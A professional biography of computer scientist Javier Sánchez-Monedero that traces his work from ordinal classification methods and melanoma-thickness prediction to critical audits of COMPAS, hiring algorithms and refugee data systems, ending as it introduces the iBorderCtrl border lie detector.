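# Javier Sánchez-Monedero: a professional biography

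## Training and doctorate in Córdoba and Granada, 2004 to 2013

Javier Sánchez-Monedero is a Spanish computer scientist who began in machine learning and later turned to its social effects. He started this later work in 2018 at Cardiff University, in a school of journalism and media, then returned to a computing department. Universidad de Córdoba's *Currículum* lists him as a distinguished researcher in that department and includes fairness, accountability and machine learning among his research areas.

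### Education and first research

Sánchez-Monedero earned a degree in computer engineering from the University of Córdoba in 2004 and another from the University of Granada in 2008. He completed a master's in multimedia technologies at Granada in 2009. According to his Cardiff University staff profile, he was a research intern at the Californian software company Real-Time Innovations in 2007 and 2008, then held a research post in Spain linked to the company and the University of Granada.

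His early research concerned distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network. In 2011 he published *Bloom Filter-Based Discovery Protocol for DDS Middleware* with Povedano-Molina, Lopez-Vega and Lopez-Soler. DDS, the Data Distribution Service, is a standard for exchanging data between machines in real time. Programs must first discover which others supply or need which data, and if each one announces its full list, traffic grows quickly as the network grows. A Bloom filter summarizes such a list as a compact row of bits, with each item switching on some of them. Sending the summary instead of the full list shortens the messages. A program that checks an item against the summary will occasionally get a false match, but it will never miss an item that is on the list.

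In 2010 he moved to Córdoba on a doctoral grant from the Andalusian government, part-funded by the European Social Fund. He joined AYRNA, the university's research group on learning and artificial neural networks, founded in 1994. Its applied work ranges from predicting pollen to matching donors and recipients in liver transplants. César Hervás-Martínez, who leads the group, supervised the doctorate with Pedro Antonio Gutiérrez, who became one of Sánchez-Monedero's most frequent co-authors. He did the research at Córdoba but was enrolled in Granada's doctoral programme in information and communication technologies, so Granada awarded the degree.

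From September to December 2011 he worked at the University of Birmingham with Peter Tiňo, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the main paper of his thesis. Between 2010 and 2012 he also coordinated teaching projects at Córdoba on the administration of distributed systems, an earlier interest of his. He defended the thesis on 4 September 2013.

### Classifiers and ordered categories

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories. Its designers supply training examples, each a set of measurements labeled with the correct category, and an algorithm fits a rule that predicts the category from the measurements. The designers then test the rule on cases kept out of training, because a rule can fit the training examples perfectly and still fail on new cases.

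In nominal classification the categories have no order, as with species of plant. In regression the answer is a number, such as the price of a house. Ordinal classification, also called ordinal regression, lies between the two because its categories have a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe, but no defined distance between them. The order makes some mistakes worse than others. If the order also shows up in the measurements, an algorithm can use it.

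Suppose two classifiers each grade ten patients on a four-step scale: healthy, mild, moderate, severe. Each gets eight right, so each has an accuracy of 80%. The first classifier's two mistakes are both one grade out, a mild case graded moderate, for example. The second classifier grades two severe cases as healthy, three grades out each time. The mean absolute error, which is the average number of grades by which the predictions miss, separates them:

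- first classifier: (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2
- second classifier: (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6

If most patients are healthy, they dominate this measure, and a classifier can misjudge the few severe cases with little effect on its score. Researchers therefore also compute the mean absolute error within each category and average those figures, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

### The thesis and its problems

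Sánchez-Monedero (2013) addressed three problems in *Retos en clasificación ordinal* ("Challenges in ordinal classification: artificial neural networks and projection-based methods"). The literature on ordinal methods was scattered and, as far as he knew, had no survey. Ordinal data are often imbalanced, with few cases in some categories. Most ordinal methods used the order of the labels but did not explicitly use any order in the measurements.

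He addressed the first problem with a taxonomy of four families of methods. Naïve approaches treat the grades as numbers, or as unordered categories with heavier penalties for mistakes further from the true grade. Binary decompositions split the task into yes-or-no questions, such as "is this case above grade 2?", and combine the answers. Augmented binary methods train a single classifier to answer all those questions. Threshold models, the most common family, assume a hidden continuous scale behind the grades. They project every case onto a line and cut the line into consecutive intervals, one per grade.

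### Minimum sensitivity

The work on imbalance came first. In 2011 he published *Weighting Efficient Accuracy and Minimum Sensitivity for Evolving Multi-Class Classifiers* with Gutiérrez, Fernández-Navarro and Hervás-Martínez, and a chapter of the thesis builds on it. The sensitivity of a category is the share of its cases that the classifier recognises, and minimum sensitivity is the lowest of these shares. If 90 of 100 patients are healthy and a classifier labels them all healthy, its accuracy is 90% but its minimum sensitivity is zero.

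The two quantities constrain each other. Write C for accuracy, S for minimum sensitivity and p for the share of cases in the smallest category. Then

S ≤ C ≤ 1 − (1 − S)p.

With S = 0 and p = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.9, as in the case of the 100 patients. The rarer the smallest category is, the higher accuracy can be even when every case in that category is misclassified.

Earlier work by colleagues had treated accuracy and minimum sensitivity as separate goals and searched for a set of best compromises between them, which took a great deal of computing. Sánchez-Monedero combined the two into one score, (1 − λ)C + λS, where C is accuracy, S is minimum sensitivity (the share of cases correctly identified in the worst-classified category), and λ sets the weight of S. He used this score with the extreme learning machine, a neural network that trains quickly because it draws the weights into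 its hidden layer at random and finds the outgoing weights in a single least-squares calculation. An evolutionary search then improved the random weights by combining candidate networks and keeping the best. Because accuracy and minimum sensitivity change in jumps, he also tried smooth substitutes and settled on one that combined the network's overall error with its error on the worst category.

He compared the methods on ten public datasets, with 30 runs of each. The chosen version reached an average minimum sensitivity (the share of cases recognised in the worst-served category) of 58.9%, against 48.8% for the same kind of network evolved for accuracy alone. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.2% against 86.8%. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between categories, was more accurate at 88.6%, but its minimum sensitivity was only 54.0%. Training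 the chosen version took about 142 seconds on average, compared with about 2,080 for the quicker form of the older two-goal search. A slower form of that search reached a minimum sensitivity of 55.6%, and the difference from the chosen version was not statistically significant, so the clearer advantage over the older approach was speed. The best value of λ varied between datasets, so it had to be tuned for each one.

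Sánchez-Monedero presented all this as a problem of class imbalance, and his examples included medical diagnosis, oil spills in radar images and fraudulent calls. The classes are the answers to be predicted, not social groups, and he did not describe the work as research on fairness.

### Pairwise class distances

The thesis proposes three new ordinal methods. One adapts the evolutionary network to ordered categories. Another gives each training case a random position on the hidden scale, within the interval for its grade, and trains a regression model to predict that position. This method worked on some datasets, but Sánchez-Monedero found that the good results did not persist when he added more data and more measures of error, which suggested using the data to determine each position instead.

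This became the main contribution, which Sánchez-Monedero, Gutiérrez, Tiňo and Hervás-Martínez published in *Neural Computation* in 2013 as *Exploitation of Pairwise Class Distances for Ordinal Classification*. The five-step method assumes that any order in the measurements will be visible between neighbouring grades, even where the overall arrangement is as twisted as a spiral.

1. For each training case, find the distance to the nearest case in the grade below and to the nearest case in the grade above. Cases in the lowest and highest grades have only one such distance.
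2. Add the two distances and divide by the largest such sum in the same grade. The result, w, is at most 1. A high value means that the case sits well clear of its neighbours.
3. Divide a line from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each of the Q grades.
4. Put a case with w = 1 at the centre of its interval and shift any other case by (1 − w)/(2Q) towards the nearer neighbouring grade. In the two end grades the best-separated cases go to 0 and 1, and the others move inwards by (1 − w)/Q.
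5. Train a regression model to predict these positions from the measurements. For a new case, predict a position and read off the grade of the interval in which it falls.

With four grades, for instance, the second grade runs from 0.25 to 0.5, and its centre is 0.375. If a case in that grade is at distance 1 from the first grade and 2 from the third, and the largest sum of these two distances in the grade is 6, then w = 3/6 = 0.5 and the shift is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. The case is closer to the first grade, so it moves down from the centre to 0.3125.

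The authors tested the method on ten real datasets, ranging in size from 24 contact-lens cases to 1,599 red wines with quality scores, using 30 random splits into training and test cases. They compared it with seven ordinal methods and a support vector machine that did not use the order of the grades. The table gives each method's average rank among the nine, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset. Kernel discriminant learning, a threshold model that groups cases of the same grade closely and separates different grades, was among the strongest of the other methods. Rank correlation measures how well the predictions preserve the order of the cases.

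| Method | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Error averaged by category | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise class distances | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Kernel discriminant learning | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine without order | 3.6 | 5.55 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The classifier that ignored order ranked best on accuracy but did much worse than the others on every measure that accounted for order. It was statistically significantly worse than the new method on the last two measures in the table. The new method was not significantly better on any measure than five of the seven ordinal methods it was compared with. Its mean absolute error, averaged over the datasets, was 0.359, compared with 0.363 for kernel discriminant learning. The argument for the new method is therefore its simplicity, since it performed about as well as more elaborate methods and a reader can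 follow it by hand.

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues also suggested why competing methods might err. Several threshold models squeeze the training cases of each grade almost to a point on the line. Where grades overlap, this can require severe distortions, and new cases may then land in the wrong interval. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because they illustrated it in detail on only one split of one dataset, of teaching-assistant evaluations, though they reported similar tendencies elsewhere. They also acknowledged that their own method relies on the single nearest neighbour, so one stray case can distort the positions. Averaging over several neighbours would help but would add another setting to tune.

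### Applications and an open question

Two applied chapters tested the ordinal approach outside the standard datasets. Sánchez-Monedero reported at his defence that, for the credit ratings of the 27 countries then in the European Union, his pairwise class distances method matched Fitch's 2010 category for 21 countries and was one category off for the other six. With so few countries, one or two cases decide which method ranks higher. On Moody's ratings, a conventional neural network got 23 countries right and his method 22, but the network's four errors totalled seven categories and his method's five errors totalled six.

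The second application sorted wind speeds at five wind farms into four levels, based on the power a turbine can produce at each. He concluded that ordinal methods improved the predictions in both applications, but the wind results support this only weakly. The best ordinal method had a mean absolute error of 0.309, compared with 0.311 for a support vector machine that ignored the order of the levels.

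Sánchez-Monedero was puzzled that methods that ignored order did better on some data that looked ordinal. In a preliminary experiment on 13 datasets, he shuffled the order of the grades and trained the classifiers again. The threshold models lost much of their accuracy, while the support vector machine, which never used the order, was almost unaffected. The losses were larger on some datasets than on others, and he inferred that an order that people see clearly in the labels may be missing from the measurements. He proposed developing a test to show in advance whether to treat a dataset as ordinal. In a later and broader comparison, *Ordinal regression methods* (2016), Gutiérrez, Pérez-Ortiz, Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found that information about order generally improves ordinal models.

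## Applied machine learning and the ORCA software, 2014 to 2018

After his doctorate, Sánchez-Monedero stayed in Andalusia and kept working with mostly the same people. Cardiff University lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Córdoba from 2014 to 2015, then as an "Associate Professor" at Universidad Loyola Andalucía, a private university, from 2015 to 2017 and at Córdoba again in 2018, the year he left for Cardiff. The English title could stand for more than one Spanish grade. He also returned to Birmingham's School of Computer Science as a visitor in 2016 and visited the meteorology department at the University of Reading in 2017.

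His closest collaborators were Pedro Antonio Gutiérrez, his former supervisor, and María Pérez-Ortiz, who earned her doctorate at Córdoba and later moved to Cambridge. The three, usually with César Hervás-Martínez, wrote on ordinal methods and applied them to medicine, finance and climate. A national project on ordinal classification and renewable energy, which ran from 2015 to 2017 with a budget of €79,200, partly funded this work. Sánchez-Monedero was one of the project's researchers, according to Universidad de Córdoba.

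### The 2016 survey

In his thesis he had complained that research on ordinal classification was scattered. The group responded with *Ordinal regression methods*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* with Gutiérrez as first author. The paper reduces the thesis's four families of methods to three: naïve approaches, binary decompositions and threshold models. It classes the fourth, augmented binary classification, with the threshold models because the two produce equivalent models.

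Sánchez-Monedero's own pairwise class distances method counts as a naïve approach because it is a regression, although it derives the numbers for the grades from the data. The authors did not include it in their experiments.

In a binary decomposition, which combines yes-or-no answers, the probability of grade 2 is the probability of being above grade 1 minus the probability of being above grade 2. If a separate classifier handles each yes-or-no question, the estimates can be inconsistent. Estimates of 0.6 for "above grade 1" and 0.7 for "above grade 2" would give grade 2 a probability of −0.1.

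Threshold models avoid the clash by placing every case on one hidden scale. The oldest in the comparison is the proportional odds model, which dates from 1980. It computes a score f for each case as a weighted sum of the measurements, and learns a threshold b for each boundary between grades. For grade q,

ln [P(grade ≤ q) / P(grade > q)] = b_q − f.

Suppose there are three grades, with thresholds at 0 and 2, and a case scores 1. The model gives a probability of 0.27 that the case is in the first grade and 0.73 that it is in the first or second. That leaves 0.46 for the second grade and 0.27 for the third.

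The authors compared 16 methods on 41 datasets. Seventeen were real ordinal problems, and the other 24 came from regression problems, such as predicting house prices, in which researchers had divided the numerical answer into five or ten categories with equal numbers of examples. Researchers in the field usually tested methods on such artificial datasets, but the survey's results give good reason to distrust them. The proportional odds model's average rank for accuracy fell from 6.0 out of 16 on the artificial data to 12.9 on the real data. Gaussian processes, a more elaborate probabilistic method, fell from 3.4 to 8.7. Both methods assume a particular distribution of errors, and the authors suggested that this assumption holds for the artificial categories but fails for real ones, which are often badly unbalanced.

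No single method was best in every comparison. On the real datasets, an ordinary support vector machine, which compares the categories two at a time and ignores their order, had the best average rank for accuracy but came fourth on mean absolute error, behind three ordinal methods. Ben-David, Sterling and Tran had argued in 2009, using accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, that ordinal classifiers might offer no meaningful advantage. The survey argues in reply that the advantage appears in measures that take the order into account.

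The advantage was moderate, though. On the real data, the top method for mean absolute error was significantly better than its rivals in 88 of 255 comparisons, significantly worse in 7, and not significantly different in 160. The survey is more useful as a guide to choosing a method. Two ordinal support vector machines offer a good balance of accuracy, error and speed, and the proportional odds model is suitable where computing time matters most.

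### Melanoma thickness

Melanoma, a skin cancer, became the main application. A patient's prognosis depends heavily on how deep the tumour has grown, which pathologists measure in millimetres after a biopsy, as the Breslow index. Surgeons use this depth to decide how much surrounding skin to remove and whether to check the lymph nodes, so estimating it from a photograph before the operation would be valuable.

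In *Machine learning methods for binary and multiclass classification of melanoma thickness*, Sáez, Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate the thickness of melanomas from dermoscopic images, which doctors take with a magnifying instrument and a light. The first author was Aurora Sáez, an image-processing researcher at the University of Seville. The team took 250 melanoma images from a published teaching atlas: 167 thin (under 0.76 mm), 54 intermediate (0.76 to 1.5 mm) and 29 thick. They described each image by 81 features of shape, colour and texture, many of them chosen because dermatologists had linked them to depth. For example, pigment looks black or brown near the surface of the skin and grey or blue further down.

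They then compared several classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the images serves once as the test set. One was a hybrid of logistic regression and a neural network whose units raise each feature to a power and multiply the results. It had the best overall accuracy on the three categories, at 68.4%. Kernel discriminant learning, the threshold model that had been a strong rival to the pairwise method in the thesis, reached 64.4%. The table gives more detailed results.

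| True category | Images | Hybrid: correct | Hybrid: called thin | Kernel discriminant: correct | Kernel discriminant: called thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 167 | 154 | 154 | 115 | 115 |
| Intermediate | 54 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 19 |
| Thick | 29 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 3 |

Labelling every melanoma thin would give an accuracy of 66.8%, so the hybrid's accuracy was barely better than no analysis at all. The hybrid recognised only 7 of the 29 thick tumours and labelled 9 of them thin, the most dangerous mistake. The ordinal method recognised 16 and labelled 3 thin, but it put 52 thin melanomas in a deeper category, compared with 13 for the hybrid. Such errors could mean wider surgery than the patient needs, and neither method was good enough to replace a biopsy.

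The hybrid did better with only two categories, thin and everything else, reaching 77.6% accuracy, though it still missed 33 of the 83 deeper tumours. Sáez and colleagues compared their work with an earlier system that had a reported accuracy of 86.5%. For that comparison they quoted 84%, the result from their best fold of ten, although the average is the fairer figure. They acknowledged that the two studies used different images and thresholds.

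They also valued the hybrid because a reader can inspect it. In the model they examined, a low level of blue raised the predicted probability of a thin melanoma and a uniform texture raised that of a deeper one, both in line with clinical observation. The multiplied terms are much harder to read, and one combines twenty features, each with its own exponent.

### Benign lesions and partial order

The first study left out harmless lesions, which a usable tool would also have to tell from melanomas. *Partial order label decomposition approaches for melanoma diagnosis* (Sánchez-Monedero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2018) added them. The new dataset had 562 images from the same atlas: 313 benign lesions, 64 melanomas *in situ* (confined to the outermost layer of skin), 102 other thin melanomas, 54 intermediate and 29 thick.

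The four melanoma categories are ordered by depth, but benign lesions fall outside that order because they don't necessarily look more like shallow melanomas than deep ones. The authors called this a partial order. In their simplest method, a logistic regression separates benign lesions from melanomas, and a proportional odds model then grades only the melanomas. A second method, the cascade, uses four yes-or-no classifiers. The first separates benign lesions from all melanomas, the second separates *in situ* melanomas from deeper ones, and the last two separate the remaining categories by depth in the same way.

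They tested these designs against standard classifiers and Inception-v3, a Google neural network that learns its own features from images. Esteva and colleagues had used that network in 2017 to classify skin diseases at a level comparable with dermatologists. Sánchez-Monedero's team took the network, already trained on about 1.28 million general images, and retrained only its final layer on the melanoma atlas. The table's third column gives the mean absolute error averaged over the five categories, and the fourth gives the error in the worst category.

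| Method | Accuracy | Average error by category | Error in worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage logistic model | 66.5% | 0.770 | 1.093 |
| Cascade of support vector machines | 57.5% | 0.764 | 0.922 |
| Ordinal support vector machine | 63.3% | 0.816 | 1.207 |
| Support vector machine without order | 66.5% | 0.910 | 1.448 |
| Inception-v3 | 63.5% | 1.292 | 2.714 |

The two-stage model matched the best accuracy and made smaller errors than the classifier that ignored order. The version of the cascade shown had the lowest errors in rare categories but was nine points less accurate. Inception-v3 had respectable accuracy but recognised no *in situ* melanomas. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues attributed this to the small number of images in the rare categories and noted that more images, or rotated and enlarged copies of the existing ones, might improve the network, so the comparison was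 a weak test of deep learning.

They also tried adding synthetic cases to the rare categories. This helped several standard methods but generally harmed the new ones, which already separate the large benign group from the rest. With synthetic cases that respected the partial order, the plain proportional odds model had an average error of 0.756, slightly better than either new method in their table. This result supports the idea of partial order, but it weakens their conclusion that a method built for the structure of the problem does better than a general one with extra data.

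The two-stage model was also tested on the simpler task of distinguishing melanomas from benign lesions. Its sensitivity (the share of melanomas it detected) was 86.6%, and its specificity (the share of benign lesions it correctly identified) was 90.6%. Earlier systems built only for that task had reported similar figures, including one with 89% for both. Grading melanoma depth was harder, and the authors said they needed more images from modern instruments.

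In 2019, *Melanoma Thickness Prediction Based on Convolutional Neural Network* adapted another pre-trained network, VGG-19, to almost the same three depth categories. It reported an overall accuracy of 87.2% on 244 images, compared with 68.4% in 2016, although overall accuracy can hide failures on thick tumours, as it did in 2016. The University of Gothenburg's *Melanoma thickness equally hard for algorithms and dermatologists to judge* describes a study in which a trained algorithm and experienced dermatologists did equally well at judging melanoma thickness from dermoscopic images.

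### Rainfall, ratings and climate

The two-stage design had a precedent in a rainfall model that Sánchez-Monedero, Gutiérrez, Hervás-Martínez and two other colleagues published in 2014. The model combined a nominal and an ordinal classifier in a hierarchy to predict whether it would rain and how much. That year, *Applied Soft Computing* published Sánchez-Monedero's work on the credit ratings of the 27 European Union countries, which he had begun in his thesis.

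Hervás-Martínez and Gutiérrez also led a project for the European Space Agency on climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a climate system shifts abruptly into another state. It ran from November 2013 to May 2014 with a budget of €28,500 and aimed to detect and analyse patterns around such shifts with ordinal regression. Sánchez-Monedero lists it among his research projects. He later co-wrote an article, with Pérez-Ortiz as first author, on using evolutionary algorithms to divide records of past climates into segments. It appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2019, after he had moved to Cardiff.

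### ORCA

Most of these experiments relied on shared code. The group had published the programs and data behind the 2016 survey, and the first melanoma study already used a tool called ORCA (Ordinal Regression and Classification Algorithms) for four of its classifiers. Sánchez-Monedero, Gutiérrez and Pérez-Ortiz (2019) presented the software in *ORCA: A Matlab/Octave Toolbox for Ordinal Regression*, a five-page article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

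ORCA includes 18 methods, most of them from the survey, along with the two-stage method from the melanoma work. It computes ten performance measures, including minimum sensitivity, the subject of his 2011 paper. A user writes a configuration file that names the datasets, methods and settings to try. ORCA then trains and tests each method on the same divisions of the data and reports the results. The authors also collected 44 public datasets, with the divisions that earlier papers had used, so that other researchers could repeat a comparison exactly.

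They said they built it to make comparisons between methods easier and to let researchers add a new method by supplying only its training step, prediction step and settings. Sánchez-Monedero describes ORCA as "free (as in freedom)", meaning that users may study and change the code as well as run it. The authors wrote their tutorials for Octave, a free program that runs much of the same code as Matlab, which is a commercial product.

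Newer tools for ordinal data have come out in Python, now the usual language of machine learning. Sharabiani, Bottle and Mahani (2025), in *OGBoost*, kept the hidden scale and the thresholds but learned the scale by gradient boosting, which adds many small models in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Rotenberg, Faria and Caffo (2026), in *Classifier Pooling for Modern Ordinal Classification*, offered a Python package that can make any ordinary classifier use the order of the categories. In their tests, the ordinal versions often beat the ordinary ones, especially with few cases or many categories. They also wrote that the field still lacks both modern methods and public software. ORCA is an obvious exception to the lack of public software, though it is of little use to people who work in Python, and its methods largely predate the current generation of machine learning.

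## Cardiff and the Data Justice Lab, from 2018

In 2018 Sánchez-Monedero moved from building classifiers to examining the ones that governments and companies use on people. He joined Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture and its Data Justice Lab, a research centre that opened in 2017 under Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Joanna Redden. The lab aimed to study how datafication affects social justice. Datafication means turning social life and work into data that organisations use to make decisions.

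Dencik also led DATAJUSTICE, the project that employed Sánchez-Monedero. The European Research Council funded it from 2018 to 2023 with about €1.38 million. *What do data rights do for workers?* (2024), which Dencik wrote with colleagues, lists her affiliation as Goldsmiths, University of London. The Data Justice Lab remains at Cardiff and lists Hintz as a co-director.

### A computer scientist among media researchers

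Cardiff University described his research as "filling the knowledge gap between social and media researchers and technology". He was also expected to audit systems and propose designs. The project's case studies combined interviews with officials, focus groups with affected communities, and analysis of policies and software. He mainly analysed the software, usually from patents, technical papers and company documents.

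In a talk in Córdoba in October 2018, *Justicia social, algoritmos y aprendizaje automático en la era del 'Big Data'* (Sánchez-Monedero, 2018), he listed ways a model can learn to discriminate. For example, the training sample may be skewed, or a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. He went through several technical corrections but asked whether they, along with ethics codes, were a "depoliticisation" of the problem. One of his closing questions was whether to build a given system at all. He also said that statistical learning will always be conservative by definition, which follows if a model learns from past decisions and repeats their pattern.

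### Refugee databases

His first working paper for the project, *The datafication of borders and management of refugees* (Sánchez-Monedero, 2018), catalogues the systems that collect data on refugees, from the camps to the asylum decision. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, kept case files in a database called proGres, used in more than 70 countries. A companion system stored ten fingerprints and two iris scans for each person. In Jordan, refugees could withdraw cash aid from bank machines that recognised their irises, but they had to register to get the money. The paper cites an internal UN audit from 2016 that questioned whether refugees in desperate need could really refuse to give biometric data.

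The European Union has run a fingerprint database, Eurodac, since 2003. It was originally meant to show which member state an asylum seeker had entered first and to prevent applications in several countries. The EU later opened it to police, who could compare asylum seekers' fingerprints with criminal records. Sánchez-Monedero reported the German Institute for Human Rights' objection that this treats asylum seekers as potential suspects. He relied on public documents and other people's investigations, and did not test the databases himself.

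He also took this work to groups that help refugees. At a workshop in Madrid in July 2019, he and his colleagues shared the programme with speakers from Red Solidaria de Acogida, a refugee support network, and an Andalusian human rights association (Dencik, Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues, 2019, *Data (in)justice and the governance of refugees*). He introduced the systems and tools, and Philippa Metcalfe, a project colleague, reported on mainland Greece.

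### What a partial audit can establish

An algorithmic audit examines what an automated decision system does, how often it errs and whom the errors affect. Ideally, auditors would have the data, source code and internal documents, and could interview the designers. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik included "partially" in the title of *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems* (2018) because none of the audits they reviewed had anything close to this access.

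Their main example was COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some US courts use it when deciding whether to hold people before trial. In March 2019 he explained the dispute over COMPAS to an audience at Medialab Prado, a cultural centre in Madrid. *¿Cómo auditar (parcialmente) los sistemas sociotécnicos?* (Sánchez-Monedero, 2019) began with two apparently incompatible findings. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had obtained COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It found that 44.8% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23.4% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received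 one did reoffend.

Both findings can be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. Suppose 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

- In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. That is 40% of the 50 who did not reoffend.
- In the second group it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly. That is 10% of the 80 who did not reoffend.

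The tool is equally reliable for each group by Northpointe's standard, but four times as harsh on the first group by ProPublica's. More data would not settle which standard is right.

The next step in the exercise was to remove information from the model. Dressel and Farid had shown in 2018 that a simple model using only age and the number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 features. The simple model still overestimated the risk for Black defendants, although it did not use race. Finally, Sánchez-Monedero asked what the model was predicting. The records show arrests, so the score estimates the risk that a person will reoffend and be arrested. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people there will look riskier.

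"Partially" therefore refers to two limits. Outsiders can measure errors if they obtain scores and outcomes, as ProPublica did, but without the model and its training data they can only guess at the causes. Even full access would not show whether arrests are a fair measure of crime, or which kind of fairness a court should prefer. The talk ended with a practical difficulty for European auditors, who need records of ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups. Many European authorities do not collect these records, and some are not allowed to.

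### From the datafied workplace to automated hiring

The third working paper, *The datafication of the workplace* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), surveyed tools for hiring, monitoring and managing staff in Europe. It covered mostly conventional jobs because earlier research had concentrated on the gig economy. TribePad, which Tesco and the BBC used, could find candidates, read their CVs and filter out the unqualified. Entelo estimated how likely people were to leave their current jobs, so that recruiters could approach them before they started looking. Many job sites recommended vacancies on the assumption that similar users want similar jobs, and ranked candidates partly on recruiters' past choices. The examples come largely from the vendors' own material, so they are better evidence of what companies were selling than of how well the tools worked.

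*Data-driven hiring, labour relations, and social justice* (2019), a conference paper on the same subject, warned that employers were gathering far more information about candidates and noted that automation could both reduce and amplify bias. Several vendors promoted their hiring tools as a way to reduce bias, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik examined that claim with Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar at Newcastle University. They presented the results in Barcelona in January 2020 at FAT*, the main conference on fairness in computing, and won a best paper award.

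In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards studied three hiring systems in use in the UK. They chose these systems because the vendors claimed to reduce discrimination and had published enough to examine. Their evidence was white papers, patents, marketing material, a recorded seminar and, in one case, source code. They had no access to the trained models, the data or even the screens that users see. They examined how the vendors understood bias and tried to remove it, but not whether the tools pick good employees.

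| System | How it assesses candidates | How the vendor looks for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics (US) | Compares results in online games with those of a firm's top performers | Statistical tests by age, gender and ethnicity, and the four-fifths rule |
| HireVue (US) | Compares video interviews and games with those of existing employees | The four-fifths rule, followed by changes to the model |
| Applied (UK) | Gives human reviewers anonymous answers to score | Charts of results by group at each stage, without a formal test |

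### How the vendors tested for bias

The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines on employee selection. An employer works out the share of each group's applicants that it selects, then divides the lowest share by the highest. A result below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. If a firm selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, so the firm fails. It would need to select at least 48 women to pass.

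The paper's example contains a slip. It takes 1,000 successful candidates from three groups and divides the smallest group's total, 320, by the largest group's, 350, to get 0.91. The rule compares selection rates, which also depend on how many people applied. If 800 people had applied from the group with 320 successes and 500 from the group with 350, the rates would be 40% and 70%, and the ratio would be 0.57.

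Pymetrics went further than the rule. Its patent reports tests on data from several clients, covering four age groups, two genders and eight ethnic categories. Some games gave different scores by age or gender, but the final score showed no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity. The company also published its auditing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use. This was the most detailed evidence from any of the three vendors, but it came from Pymetrics itself, and a test can miss a real difference if the sample is small.

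HireVue described two remedies. The first is to find features that disadvantage a protected group, remove them and train the model again. In the company's example, the best technical support staff speak slowly, but slow speech is more common among men, so the model should ignore it. The second, set out in a patent, changes what the model tries to minimise:

total error = error for group A + error for group B + … + penalty

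Each group's error counts equally, however small the group, and the penalty applies whenever the model breaks the four-fifths rule. Sánchez-Monedero had worked on a similar problem in 2011, when he rewarded a classifier for its performance on the category it classified worst. He and his co-authors doubted that the patent's method would work well with many groups, because each added term weakens the others and can keep the model from reaching a solution. HireVue had published no test results for the method.

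The paper's broader objections apply to any system that learns from a firm's current staff. If the firm has favoured certain people in the past, its "top performers" will reflect that. The data also leave out the people the firm rejected, so nobody can tell how many good candidates it turned away or whether they came mostly from one group.

Testing one characteristic at a time can also hide discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a firm selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Hispanic men and 60 Hispanic women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, as do white and Hispanic applicants, so the firm passes both tests, but white women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white men. The Pymetrics tests did not include such comparisons. Neither disability nor social class appeared in the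 vendors' examples or tests.

### Why a US test fits UK law poorly

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A tribunal may compare the proportions affected in each group, as in the US, but UK law sets no decisive ratio. Under the official code, the significance of a difference depends on context, including the number of people involved. A product could therefore pass the four-fifths rule and still break UK law.

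An employer can also defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving money alone is not enough. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues argued that software cannot settle such questions in advance because judges weigh the facts of each case. Vendors like the four-fifths rule partly because a programmer can write it in a line of code.

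They thought that data protection law might help candidates more than equality law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people object to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Explicit consent is one exception, but European regulators had said that workers can rarely consent freely because employers have so much power over them. Sánchez-Monedero and his co-authors concluded that fully automated hiring might be illegal in the EU.

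They also explained why this might fail in practice. Few firms leave the whole decision to a machine, and the law did not specify how much a manager must do beyond approving its choice. An employer with thousands of applications might also claim that automation is necessary. Candidates might still have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but no UK court had yet ruled on what that required. The legal analysis dates from 2019, when EU law still applied in the UK, so it is not a guide to current UK law. The argument about exporting a US test does not depend on those details.

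### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

iBorderCtrl was a research project that began in 2016 with €4.5 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. It aimed to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders and make them more secure, and it planned pilot tests in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard while software looked for tiny facial movements, which the project called "biomarkers of deceit".

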